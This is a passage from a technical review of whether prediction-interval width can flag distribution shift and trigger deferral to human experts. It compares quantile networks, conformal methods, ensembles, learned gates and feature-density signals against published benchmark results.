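On the random split, the quantile network's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes on average, but coverage fell to 85% under mild shift and 46% under hard shift. Its typical (root-mean-square) prediction error rose from 0.050 to 0.391 of the outcome's full range. The table compares the network with seven other methods, giving widths and errors as fractions of the same range.

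| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift | Error, random split | Error, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.050 | 0.391 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.054 | 0.186 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.190 |
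| CQR on boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.052 | 0.190 |
| Constant margin on boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.051 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.044 | 0.209 |
| Calibrated Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.214 |

Under mild shift, the quantile network's average loss of coverage varied too much to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but coverage in the worst subgroup was only 77%. In the concrete, yacht and naval turbine datasets, Lawal and colleagues formed the subgroups from the shift variable itself, so worst-subgroup coverage there shows how coverage changes with distance from the source.

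The loss of coverage under hard shift was significant across datasets and seeds for nine of the 11 methods that always return an interval, including the quantile network. Only one of the 11 had lower average coverage than the quantile network. But the methods' ranking changed so much between datasets that Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in interval quality. Their test used only seven datasets, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

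The quantile network's results also varied between datasets. On the power-plant data, it scored best of all 11 methods under hard shift on a measure that combines interval width and misses. The typical method's error grew only 1.4-fold there, and the trend learned in cooler hours presumably continued into hotter ones. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply at high speed, the typical method's error grew 70-fold. The average coverage of 46% is therefore a poor predictor of coverage in any particular application.

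Under hard shift, the tree models had about half the quantile network's error, but their intervals contained only slightly more of the outcomes. Tree models cannot predict values far outside the range of outcomes in the training data, whereas a ReLU network extrapolates along a slope that may soon be wrong.

Conformal calibration would probably not have fixed the network's coverage under shift. It raised the coverage of boosted quantile trees from 81% to 96% on the random split, but only from 48% to 56% under hard shift. The margin it added was large enough for the errors on source data, but the errors on target data were several times larger.

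### Extrapolation and conditional shift

Average coverage across the 11 methods was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional shifts. The two conditional shifts happened to be small. A typical method's error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the aircraft engines and 2 on the air sensor, compared with factors of 3.6 to 70 on every extrapolation dataset except the power plant. Across all 77 combinations of method and dataset, coverage tended to fall more where error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so a larger conditional shift could reduce coverage as much as extrapolation did.

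Conditional shift is also harder to notice, because interval width does not change when only the relation between input and outcome changes. Methods whose intervals widen with distance from the training data had no advantage on the air sensor dataset, where few inputs were outside the training range. The two Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage on that dataset, at 71% and 72%, although they had the highest average coverage over all seven datasets.

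These figures leave out weighted CQR, which can abstain and did so on most hard-shift inputs.

### Three mechanisms of failure

Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to different mechanisms in trees, Gaussian processes and ensembles.

Tree models give constant predictions outside the range of their training data. On the buildings data, a quantile forest and CQR on boosted trees both predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%. The observed average was 25.4. Every tree-based method covered between 2% and 4% of these outcomes, and none of the outcomes on the yacht data. The interval width also stays constant, so a width threshold would defer a building with 40% glazing only if it also deferred an otherwise identical building with 25%. Shen and Meinshausen also found low coverage outside the training range for quantile forests and for linear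 quantile regression, which extrapolates in a straight line.

**Gaussian process intervals widen by an amount that depends on the kernel.** A Gaussian process predicts from nearby training cases, and its kernel is an assumed formula for how quickly the similarity between outcomes fades with distance. The kernel also affects how wide the intervals become far from the data. With a common smooth kernel, the intervals on the naval data were twice as wide as the outcome's full range and covered every outcome. Lawal and colleagues call this "a correct but useless statement", which is fair for someone who needs a prediction. For deferral, such wide intervals are the right output, because they would send every case to a person and a typical method's error grew 14-fold on those data. On the buildings data, however, intervals from the same kernel covered 8% of outcomes.

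**Ensemble intervals widen too little.** Each of the five networks in the ensemble predicts an average and a variance, and the combined interval widens when their predictions differ. Under hard shift, the predictions differed more where the errors were larger, but not by enough, and the intervals covered 60% of outcomes. Outside the training data, each network's predictions continue in a straight line, so the ensemble does not flag the shift if the slopes happen to agree.

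The quantile network does not fit any of these descriptions exactly. Its predictions can keep changing where a tree's would stay constant, and there are no other networks to compare its predictions with. Its interval widens only if the two bounds happen to diverge.

### Settings chosen on source data

Lawal and colleagues tested whether trying several settings of a method can find one that behaves well under shift. They tested eight methods, usually with eight candidate settings each. For the quantile network, the candidates differed in layer size, learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They scored each interval by its width plus, if the outcome fell outside it, 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound. Lower scores are better, and an interval 20 months wide that misses by one month scores 60.

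They chose the setting with the best score on held-out source data, then checked whether it still beat the default on the test data.

| Test data | Correlation between gain on source validation and gain on test | Runs in which the chosen setting beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, choosing settings by source validation did no better than picking at random between the chosen setting and the default. Individual choices still had large effects. On the naval data, choosing the kernel this way reduced the calibrated Gaussian process's coverage from 100% to 54%, while on the buildings data it raised coverage from 25% to 72%.

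These gains are in interval score, so they do not directly show whether tuning can improve a deferral rule. But the cause is general, since we cannot use source data to distinguish between networks that differ only in the new region.

### Does width rank the errors?

Intervals with poor coverage might still be widest for the cases with the largest errors. Lawal and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation between width and error, which is 1 if both rank the cases in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Under hard shift, the median correlation across datasets was 0.65 for the ensemble, 0.22 to 0.23 for the two tree quantile models, and about zero for the constant margin. The ensemble's mean was lower, at 0.52, so its ranking was much weaker on some datasets.

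Lawal and colleagues include the quantile network in a plot of these correlations but do not give its value in the text. The ensemble's result cannot stand in for it, because part of the ensemble's width comes from differences between its members. The tree results do not apply either, because tree predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, unlike those of ReLU networks.

Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling could restore the ensemble's coverage, because its widths are in roughly the right order, but could not make the trees' widths informative. If the deferral threshold is a percentile of source widths, rescaling would not change which cases the system defers, and neither would the uniform margin in CQR.

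A high correlation among shifted cases also doesn't mean the system will defer them, because all their intervals could still be narrower than the threshold.

### Does width rise?

Falling coverage means that errors have grown relative to the width of the intervals. The intervals may still have widened, perhaps enough to trigger deferral, so coverage of 46% does not by itself rule out width as a flag.

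The averages published by Lawal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the quantile network's intervals widened under shift. If errors are approximately normal, an interval with 90% coverage is about 3.3 times as wide as the root-mean-square error, which gives a width of about 0.16 of the outcome range on the random split. Under hard shift the average width was 0.27, which suggests that the intervals became about two-thirds wider while the error grew almost eightfold. These averages combine seven datasets, and a few whose intervals widened sharply could account for most of the rise in width.

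An increase of that size could be useful. Suppose source widths are roughly normal, with a standard deviation equal to 30% of their mean, and the threshold defers the widest 5%. If every interval became two-thirds wider, the system would defer about 64% of cases. The remaining 36% would still get an answer, often with an interval that misses the true value.

Other evidence shows a much weaker response. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports the coverage and width of 90% CQR intervals, built on boosted trees, for the tensile strength of steel in megapascals (MPa).

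| Data held out for testing | Coverage | Average width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

When the test records came from unseen sources, coverage fell by 53 percentage points, but the average interval became only 9% wider. Under the same assumptions as before, that increase in width would raise the deferral rate from 5% to only about 11%, although 62% of the intervals miss the true value. With unseen grades, coverage also fell, and the intervals became slightly narrower. Trees are a poor guide to how networks behave outside their training data, but these results show that the width of a calibrated quantile interval can stay almost the same while its coverage falls sharply.

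Volkov and colleagues also point out that unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily reduce coverage. If a model's error is always one unit, an interval extending one unit on either side of its prediction contains the outcome for every input, familiar or not. Even a flag that detected unfamiliar inputs perfectly would then defer cases that the model predicts as well as any others.

A smaller test in *UQ-SHRED* (2026) includes a recurrent quantile network, a type designed for sequences. Models trained on a single simulated run of a detonation engine had to reconstruct pressure and temperature from 16 sensors. One test run started close to the training conditions and another started further away. The test measured the gap between actual and intended coverage, averaged over several interval levels. With CQR calibration, the quantile network's gap grew from 3.6 percentage points on the closer run to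 14.9 on the further one. The gap for a constant conformal margin grew from 3.6 to 7.5 points, while the gap for an ensemble of ten networks shrank from 13.4 to 7.0. The ensemble's intervals may have been too wide on the closer run, since the measure also counts excess coverage as an error.

*UQ-SHRED* proposes a method that also uses one network, trained with a different loss. Its 95% intervals were 2% wider on the further run, while its error rose by 24% for pressure and 30% for temperature. This is one simulated system and a modest shift, but it is another case where a single network's intervals barely widened as its predictions got worse.

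### Small tables and large images

The engineering benchmark has only seven datasets, three from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. Lawal and colleagues chose the shift variable and cut-off for each, and the averages depend on these choices because a different cut-off could make a hard shift milder or harsher. The hard shift separates earlier records from later ones only for the air sensor. The near-zero coverage of trees on two datasets is harder to dismiss, because it follows directly from how trees extrapolate.

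The networks were small, with 4 to 15 numerical inputs and at most 3,000 training rows. Such networks are less likely than deep image networks to drift towards a constant output, and that drift could widen the intervals. Gustafsson and colleagues trained deep image networks, which are more relevant here, and found strong evidence that coverage falls under shift. But they measured interval length only on validation images from the source, so their benchmark does not show whether the intervals widened on the shifted images.

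## Experiments on deferring when the interval is wide

If a model predicts the average outcome well and its errors come mostly from noise, deferring the cases with the widest intervals is close to the best rule. This rule works much worse on shifted data, and even on familiar data it can defer cases whose intervals are correct.

### The best rule for squared error

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved that a threshold on variance is the best way to defer when answers cost their squared error and each deferral costs a fixed amount λ. The best prediction for an input x is the average outcome among cases with that input. Its expected squared error is the conditional variance σ²(x), so answering is cheaper than deferring when

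$$\sigma^2(x)\le\lambda.$$

If a manual reading carries the same penalty as a 10-month error, λ is 100, and the system should defer every radiograph whose outcomes have a standard deviation above 10 months. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the difference between σ²(x) and λ, which is small near the threshold.

A hospital that knows how many images its staff can read, but not the value of λ, can fix the deferral rate instead. If it defers the cases whose σ²(x) is above the 95th percentile, no other rule that defers at most 5% of cases gives a lower mean squared error on the rest.

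Interval width is a reasonable substitute for variance. With normal noise, an exact 90% interval is 3.3 standard deviations wide, so ranking cases by width or by variance gives the same order. The order can differ if some inputs have a small risk of a very large error, which raises the variance much more than it moves the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The proof assumes that the model can predict the true average outcome, f\*(x). If a network predicts f(x) instead, its expected squared error is

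$$\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose expert readings of newborns' hands have a standard deviation of 4 months, but the network's estimates are 20 months too high. The expected squared error is 16 + 400 = 416, far above a λ of 100. A rule that uses only the variance would not defer, because 16 is below 100. The squared bias, 400 here, can grow on unfamiliar inputs but does not affect the width of an exact quantile interval.

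### How much a fixed threshold can help

A system that defers cases with intervals wider than the 95th percentile of source widths still defers 5% of cases after a shift that leaves the widths unchanged. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 radiographs a month, and a new reading standard lowers coverage from 90% to 56% without changing the images. The system still defers 50 radiographs and answers the other 950. If coverage is unrelated to width, the number of those 950 whose intervals miss the true value rises from 95 to 418.

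Even a perfect choice of those 50 radiographs would help very little. Let r be the deferral rate, and let c, a and d be the coverage among all cases, answered cases and deferred cases. Then

$$c=(1-r)\,a+r\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\le\frac{c}{1-r}.$$

With c = 56% and r = 5%, coverage among the answered cases is at most 59%. The system would have to defer at least 38% of cases to raise it to 90%. A width threshold can therefore compensate for a large loss of coverage only if the shift widens enough intervals to push the deferral rate far above 5%.

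It also matters which images the engineer uses to set the threshold. Denis and colleagues use unlabelled inputs, and with 1,000 of them the actual deferral rate is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of a 5% target. Using images from the new hospital would keep the manual workload at about 5% after any shift, but the deferral rate could then no longer serve as a warning.

### A variance threshold on shifted images

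Gustafsson and colleagues ran the closest test of a width threshold under real shift. Besides their quantile networks, they trained networks that predict a mean and a variance for each image. With these, they deferred every image whose predicted variance exceeded the 95th percentile on validation data. The width of a Gaussian interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so this rule is equivalent to a threshold on width.

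The table gives averages over five networks with 90% intervals. The last column follows from the equation above and is approximate.

| Quantity to predict | Deferred | Coverage, all | Coverage, answered | Coverage, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, trained on middle values | 31% | 54% | 69% | 22% |
| Heart volume | 31% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| Building area | 29% | 70% | 73% | 63% |
| Skin lesion area | 22% | 80% | 80% | 79% |
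| Chair angle, trained on middle values | 8% | 62% | 65% | 32% |
| Regional wealth | 7% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| Cell count, trained without middle values | 2.5% | 66% | 65% | 95% |
| Brain tumour area | 2.1% | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Chair angle, trained without middle values | 1.9% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 0.1% | 59% | 59% | – |

The rule worked best on images with cell counts outside the training range. It deferred 31% of these images, and only about a fifth of the deferred images had intervals that contained the true count. Even so, only 69% of the intervals for the remaining images contained the true count, well short of 90%.

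For heart volumes and skin lesions, the deferral rate rose to between four and six times its source level, but the intervals for deferred images were almost as reliable as those for answered ones. A jump from 5% to 31% would clearly alert someone monitoring the whole stream, but deferral did little to protect the patients whose images the system still answered.

The result for cell nuclei is the most worrying, because about 41% of the intervals missed the true value. A threshold that should defer about 113 of 2,267 source images deferred only about three of the 2,267 test images, so high predicted variances were rarer in the test set. Kang and colleagues saw variance rise when they rotated images or added noise, but this result shows that the variance predicted by deep image networks does not always rise under a real shift.

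These networks used a Gaussian loss. Gustafsson and colleagues did not test a width threshold on their quantile networks, and no published experiment appears to have tested one under a real shift on a network trained with pinball loss.

### Width against a learned gate

Rubi and Katz made the most detailed comparison between interval width and another way of choosing which cases to answer. They used 18 tabular datasets, ranging from 308 to about 582,000 cases, and two image datasets, one of bone-age radiographs and one of faces labelled with age. Their network outputs a 95% interval and a point estimate that always lies inside it.

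The network also has two gates, extra outputs that score whether it should answer. One gate learns to reject likely misses, and the other learns to reject point estimates badly placed within their intervals. The system answers only if both scores pass thresholds set on validation data.

To separate the choice of cases to defer from the quality of the predictions, Rubi and Katz used one network's predictions and ranked the test cases by interval width, by a learned gate, and by an oracle with access to the actual losses. They also trained ensembles of five interval networks and ranked cases by how much the members' point estimates or bounds differed.

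The next table gives each signal's AUROC for identifying two kinds of failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance. A large point error here means an above-median error in a case whose interval contains the outcome.

| Signal | Interval misses | Large point errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
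| Gate trained on intervals | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gate trained on point estimates | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble disagreement, point estimates | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble disagreement, bounds | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Interval width is good at flagging large point errors, partly because of the network's design. If the estimate and the outcome both lie inside the interval, the error cannot exceed the width. Width is worse than chance at flagging misses, because intervals that miss the outcome tend to be narrower than those that contain it.

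The choice between the width threshold and the gates affects the answers that reach users. At an acceptance rate of about 70%, the median miss rate among answered cases was 11.3% with the width threshold and 5.4% with the gates. The miss rates were 30% and 19% on a dataset of wine ratings, but 4.5% and 3.9% on a dataset of medical charges, where the choice made little difference.

The intervals the gates accepted were 9.3% wider than those the width threshold accepted, but they did better on the interval score that Lawal and colleagues also used. The gates reduced the penalty for misses by a median of 71%. In a separate comparison, a single gate beat width on all 20 datasets. It closed a median 87% of the gap between width and the oracle on the interval score, and 59% on point error.

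The gate's advantage was smallest where the noise was nearly the same for every input. On about 172,000 photographs of faces, it closed only 8% of the gap on the interval score and 1% on point error. For bone age, it closed 54% and 34%, but that test set had only 200 images.

The bone-age test also shows how unreliable a planned deferral rate can be. A gate set to accept 90% of images accepted 68% of the test set, and a gate set to accept 30% accepted none. Rubi and Katz attribute this to the small test set. But if the true acceptance rate were 90%, the rate measured on 200 images would have a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, so a 22-point gap needs another cause, such as overfitting or a difference between the validation and test images.

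Ensemble disagreement was worse than the ensemble's own interval width at choosing which cases to answer. Ranking by either kind of disagreement gave worse point error than ranking by width on 18 of the 20 datasets. On the New York taxi data, however, disagreement beat width on both point error and the interval score. These test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding by Lawal and colleagues that an ensemble's interval widths ranked errors fairly well under hard shift.

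### Why narrow intervals missed more often

If a model had perfect conditional coverage, every 95% interval would have the same 5% chance of missing the true value. Width would then be unrelated to misses, and its AUROC for detecting them would be 0.5. A value of 0.38 means coverage depends on the input, and fitting error is one possible cause.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8 months for every child, so the exact 95% interval is 31 months wide. An overfitted network gives half the children intervals that are 20 months wide and the other half intervals that are 44 months wide. If the intervals are centered correctly, coverage is 79% for the narrow ones and 99% for the wide ones. Deferring the children with wide intervals lowers coverage among the remaining predictions from 89% to 79%.

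A network that varies its widths too little has the opposite problem. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 months for easy images and 12 for hard ones, and the network gives them intervals 24 and 39 months wide. Coverage is then 99.7% for the easy images and 90% for the hard ones, so deferring the wide intervals raises coverage on the remaining images. Wide intervals can therefore miss either more or less often than narrow ones, depending on the network.

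Rubi and Katz's results suggest fitting error. If exactly 5% of all intervals missed, the miss rate among the 70% that the system answered could not exceed 0.05/0.70, or 7.1%. The median miss rate with the width threshold was 11.3%, so the intervals on a typical dataset must have missed more than 5% of test outcomes before the system deferred any.

The training loss is another possible cause. Rubi and Katz used a loss that, unlike the pinball loss, minimizes the average width of the intervals that contain their outcomes, with a penalty if average coverage falls below 95%. It does not require 95% coverage at each input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 96% of cases and 20 for the other 4%, intervals with exactly 95% coverage at each input have an average width of 6.9. A network can get a lower loss by giving the noisy cases intervals of almost no width, which nearly always miss,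 and covering 99% of the others with intervals 5.1 wide. Average coverage is still 95%, but none of the noisy cases would be deferred for having a wide interval.

The exact quantiles minimize the pinball loss at every input, so this trade does not lower the loss. The AUROC of 0.38 may therefore understate how well a quantile network would perform. Overfitting could still push a quantile network in the same direction, since Bai and colleagues traced much of its under-coverage to bounds that are too low for some inputs and too high for others.

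### A test that resembles a shift

Rubi and Katz also tested whether the system responds to something like a shift. For each tabular dataset, they found the input variable that best tracked the model's errors and treated the 20% of test cases with the highest values of that variable as a shifted tail. They kept the thresholds for 70% acceptance and measured how much more often the system abstained in the tail.

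The abstention rate rose by a median of 4.6 percentage points with the width threshold and 19.3 points with the gate. From a starting rate of 30%, it would rise to about 35% and 49% of the tail. Abstention rose more with the gate on 15 of the 18 datasets. On the datasets where all the signals could be compared, abstention rose by 13.1 points when it was based on disagreement between the ensemble's point estimates, and by 16.5 points when it was based on disagreement between its bounds.

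On the diamond-price, retail-sales and taxi datasets, the gate abstained on 73% to 96% of the tail. On the same datasets, the width threshold's abstention rate changed by less than 30 percentage points in the tail and sometimes fell. On two other datasets, both methods abstained less often in the tail, which suggests that the tail of the chosen variable was an easier region.

Rubi and Katz acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than artificially corrupting the inputs would give, because they chose the tail by its errors. A more basic limitation is that the training and test sets were mostly random splits of the same data, so the networks had trained on plenty of cases from the tail. The gate could learn from those cases that errors were common there.

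In a region with no training data, the pinball loss does not constrain the interval width, and the gate's loss likewise does not constrain the gate's output. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can learn to recognize familiar cases that are hard to predict, but not that a gate trained only on older children would recognize a newborn's hand as unfamiliar.

*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* deals with this gap by adding a penalty for accepting inputs. The penalty is the same in every part of the input space, however much data that part contains. Let p(x) be the density of training inputs, δ the cost of abstaining and κ the size of the penalty. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the system accepts an input when

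$$p(x)\times\text{expected loss}+\kappa\;\le\;p(x)\,\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{expected loss}\;\le\;\delta-\frac{\kappa}{p(x)}.$$

The system applies a stricter standard for acceptance to rarer inputs. If δ is 30 and κ/p(x) is 2 for common inputs, the system accepts an expected loss of up to 28. For inputs ten times rarer, the limit is 10. Where there are no data, the system abstains no matter how small the penalty is.

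Training applies the penalty to random inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. Networks trained this way on handwritten digits abstained more often on images unlike the training data. A radiograph has far more pixels than a digit image, and random pixel values look like static, so the method may teach a network little about images from another hospital's scanner.

### Coverage among the accepted cases

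The marginal guarantee that Romano and colleagues proved for CQR does not apply to the answered cases alone. The gates have the same problem, and Rubi and Katz state that their accepted cases have no coverage guarantee.

The acceptance rate limits how much selection can raise the miss rate. If 10% of all intervals miss, the miss rate among the answered cases is at most 10% divided by the acceptance rate, which is 10.5% when the system answers 95% of cases and 14.3% when it answers 70%. When few cases are selected, the miss rate can rise far above its target. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier drug-discovery analysis in which the target miss rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong.

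Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by choosing which calibration cases to use. They swap each accepted new case with each calibration case in turn and check whether the calibration case would have been accepted in its place. The calibration cases that pass form a reference set, and their scores determine the margin. Given that the new case was accepted, it is exchangeable with the cases in this set.

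If the system compares the network's original width with a fixed threshold, the reference set is every calibration case below that threshold. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration cases are below it and 95 of their intervals miss, for 88% coverage. For a 90% target, the new margin is the 721st smallest of the 800 scores, so at most 79 of the recalibrated intervals miss.

The calculation is slightly harder if the threshold applies to the width after conformal calibration, because the width then includes the margin, and swapping two cases can change the margin. Jin and Ren show that it is enough to consider the scores ranked just above and below the one that sets the margin. The resulting intervals are only slightly wider than necessary.

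Recalibration can also push an accepted interval over the length limit that got it accepted. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, guarantee that every reported interval stays within the limit. For CQR with a limit of τ, the largest margin that a case can receive is

$$A(x)=\frac{\tau-(U(x)-L(x))}{2}.$$

They then calculate the smallest miss rate at which the interval would still fit, by adding one to the number of calibration scores above A(x) and dividing the sum by n + 1. In the earlier CQR example, the three largest of the ten calibration scores are 1, 3 and 5 months. If the limit is 30 months, an interval that starts 20 months wide can grow by 5 months on each side. No score exceeds 5, so it fits at a miss rate of 1/11, or 9%. An interval that starts 24 months wide can grow by only 3 months on each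 side. One score exceeds 3, so the smallest miss rate at which it fits is 2/11, or 18%. The method uses these rates to decide which intervals to report.

The guarantee of Gazin and colleagues limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero when no interval is reported. Jin and Ren point out that this does not solve the selection problem when cases arrive one at a time. A system that reports intervals for 10% of patients and misses every time has a false coverage rate of only 10%, because each deferred patient counts as zero. For a decision about a single patient, a guarantee of coverage given acceptance is more useful.

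Both methods assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases before selection, so neither method's guarantee holds after a shift. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of source widths, the reference set contains 95% of the calibration cases, so the margin usually changes little. On the cell-nuclei images, where the variance threshold deferred almost nothing and 41% of the intervals missed the true value, a correction that small could not have restored 90% coverage.

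A hospital can instead measure coverage among its own accepted cases. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes the simplest method, which is to count how many accepted intervals contain the outcome in a labelled sample not used for training. If experts read 200 accepted radiographs from the new hospital and 176 of the intervals contain their readings, estimated coverage is 88%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The sample need not be exchangeable with the source data, but the estimate applies only to patients like those in the sample.

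## Experiments that add a second signal

A threshold on predicted variance deferred almost none of the cell-nuclei images, although about 41% of the intervals missed the true value. To catch such cases, a system needs a signal other than the estimated noise. One option is to use the network's internal features, which takes little extra computation. Another is to train or save several versions of the network and check where their predictions disagree, which takes more computing resources. A third is to compare a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting with inputs from the old one, but someone has to collect that batch first.

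An engineer can keep the width rule and defer a case when either signal passes its own threshold. If both thresholds are at the 95th percentile on source data, the system defers between 5% and 10% of familiar cases, depending on how often the two signals flag the same ones.

### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed a signal for unfamiliar inputs alongside their quantile method. A classifier could detect unfamiliar images by outputting 0 for hand X-rays from the source hospital and 1 for some other kind of image. The best classifier depends on what the other images are, which nobody knows in advance, but any such classifier outputs 0 on the source images. The method therefore trains many different functions, called certificates, to output 0 on the training data. Clearly non-zero outputs suggest that a new input is unfamiliar.

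Let φ(x) be the features in the last hidden layer of a trained network, and let each of the k columns of the matrix C be one linear certificate. Training leaves the network unchanged and minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c\big(C^\top\varphi(x_i),\,0\big)+\lambda\,\lVert C^\top C-I_k\rVert,$$

where ℓ_c is a loss, such as squared error, that penalizes outputs other than zero. Setting C to zero would minimize the first term, but the certificates would then output zero for every input. The second term prevents this by pushing the certificates to have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions. The score for a new input is ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖², and the system defers if the score exceeds a high percentile of the source scores. The only addition to the network is one small linear layer.

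Training with squared error aligns the certificates with the directions in which the training features vary least. Suppose a network has two features, centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular one. A single certificate will point in the narrow direction. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of source cases score below 3.8. A new image 5 units out in the narrow direction scores 25, so the system defers it. Another image could lie 40 units out in the wide direction, four standard deviations from the centre, and still get an ordinary score.

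Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz draw the same conclusion from a theorem for normally distributed data. Certificates can separate two distributions only if the directions in which the data vary little differ enough between them.

The certificates also miss images whose features are all zero, because those images get a score of zero, the lowest possible. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce smaller features. If the features shrank all the way to zero, a quantile network might revert to a wide interval, and the width rule could then flag images that the certificates miss.

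The detection tests used image classifiers, not quantile networks. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz trained networks on five of the ten classes in each of four datasets, then tested whether each signal could separate new images of those classes from images of the other five. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Objects | Clothing | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
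| Certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Certificates without regularization | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training cases | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Classifier trained on both groups | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Certificates averaged 0.90 and entropy 0.87, but a quantile network has no class probabilities from which to compute entropy. At 0.90, a threshold that defers 5% of familiar images would catch only about 57% of unfamiliar ones, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

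These results may not hold for regression. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz suggest training the certificates with the same loss as the main task, which for a quantile network would be the pinball loss. Linear certificates trained with squared error find the principal components with the least variance, and the method based on principal components did only slightly better than chance.

### Feature density and nearest neighbours

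Gustafsson and colleagues tested two other feature-based signals, this time in regression. They ran each trained network on its training images and saved the 512 features it computed for each image. The first signal was density, which they estimated by fitting a mixture of four normal distributions to these feature vectors. The system deferred an image if its density was below the 5th percentile on validation images. The second signal was the average distance in feature space to the ten nearest training images, and the system deferred an image if this distance was above the 95th percentile.

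They added both signals to the Gaussian networks from the variance-threshold test. Both signals use only the features, and an engineer could compute them the same way for a quantile network. The table shows the share of test images answered and the coverage of their 90% intervals, averaged over five networks.

| Quantity to predict | Coverage, all | Answered, density | Coverage, density | Answered, neighbours | Coverage, neighbours |
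|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, trained on middle values | 54% | 54% | 89% | 57% | 86% |
| Cell count, trained without middle values | 66% | 49% | 89% | 54% | 87% |
| Chair angle, trained on middle values | 62% | 66% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Chair angle, trained without middle values | 69% | 65% | 91% | 67% | 91% |
| Regional wealth | 84% | 94% | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | 91% | 74% |
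| Brain tumour area | 87% | 97% | 88% | 95% | 89% |
| Skin lesion area | 80% | 85% | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59% | 91% | 60% | 85% | 61% |
| Building area | 70% | 65% | 77% | 84% | 65% |

On the synthetic images, density worked almost exactly as a shift flag should. When the training images had only middle cell counts, about half the test images were inside the training range, and the system answered 54% of the test images. Interval coverage rose from 54% to 89%, compared with 69% for the variance threshold. Density also worked when the middle counts were missing from training, where the variance threshold had not helped.

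On the heart images, the same density rule did little better than deferring at random. It deferred 29% of the images, enough to have removed all of the 27% whose intervals missed the true volume, but coverage among the remaining images rose only from 73% to 75%. About 68% of the deferred intervals were correct, close to the 73% for all images. The variance threshold had done about as well as the density rule.

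On the aerial photographs, the nearest-neighbour rule lowered coverage from 70% to 65%, which implies that about 94% of the intervals it withheld were correct. Austrian countryside may look very different from a US city, but its building area may still be easy to estimate, for instance if it contains few buildings.

Density was more useful as an alarm for the whole stream. On the cell-nuclei images it deferred about 9%, nearly twice the planned 5%, which would have given an engineer watching the deferral rate good reason to investigate. But coverage among the answered images was still only 60%.

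Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why density worked so much better on synthetic images than on real ones. They suggest that real images may need a better model of the feature distribution. Changing the number of mixture components or neighbours made no consistent difference. Averaging densities from five networks instead of using one still left heart-volume coverage at 80%, the same as without deferral.

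The features may be part of the problem. A network trained to predict one number may discard differences between images that don't help it predict that number. This loss of information, called feature collapse, can give an unfamiliar image features much like those of familiar ones, and no density model fitted to the features can then tell them apart.

### Output layers that track distance

Distance-aware networks try to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much the network can distort distances between inputs. If h(x) is the vector of features, the aim is

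$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

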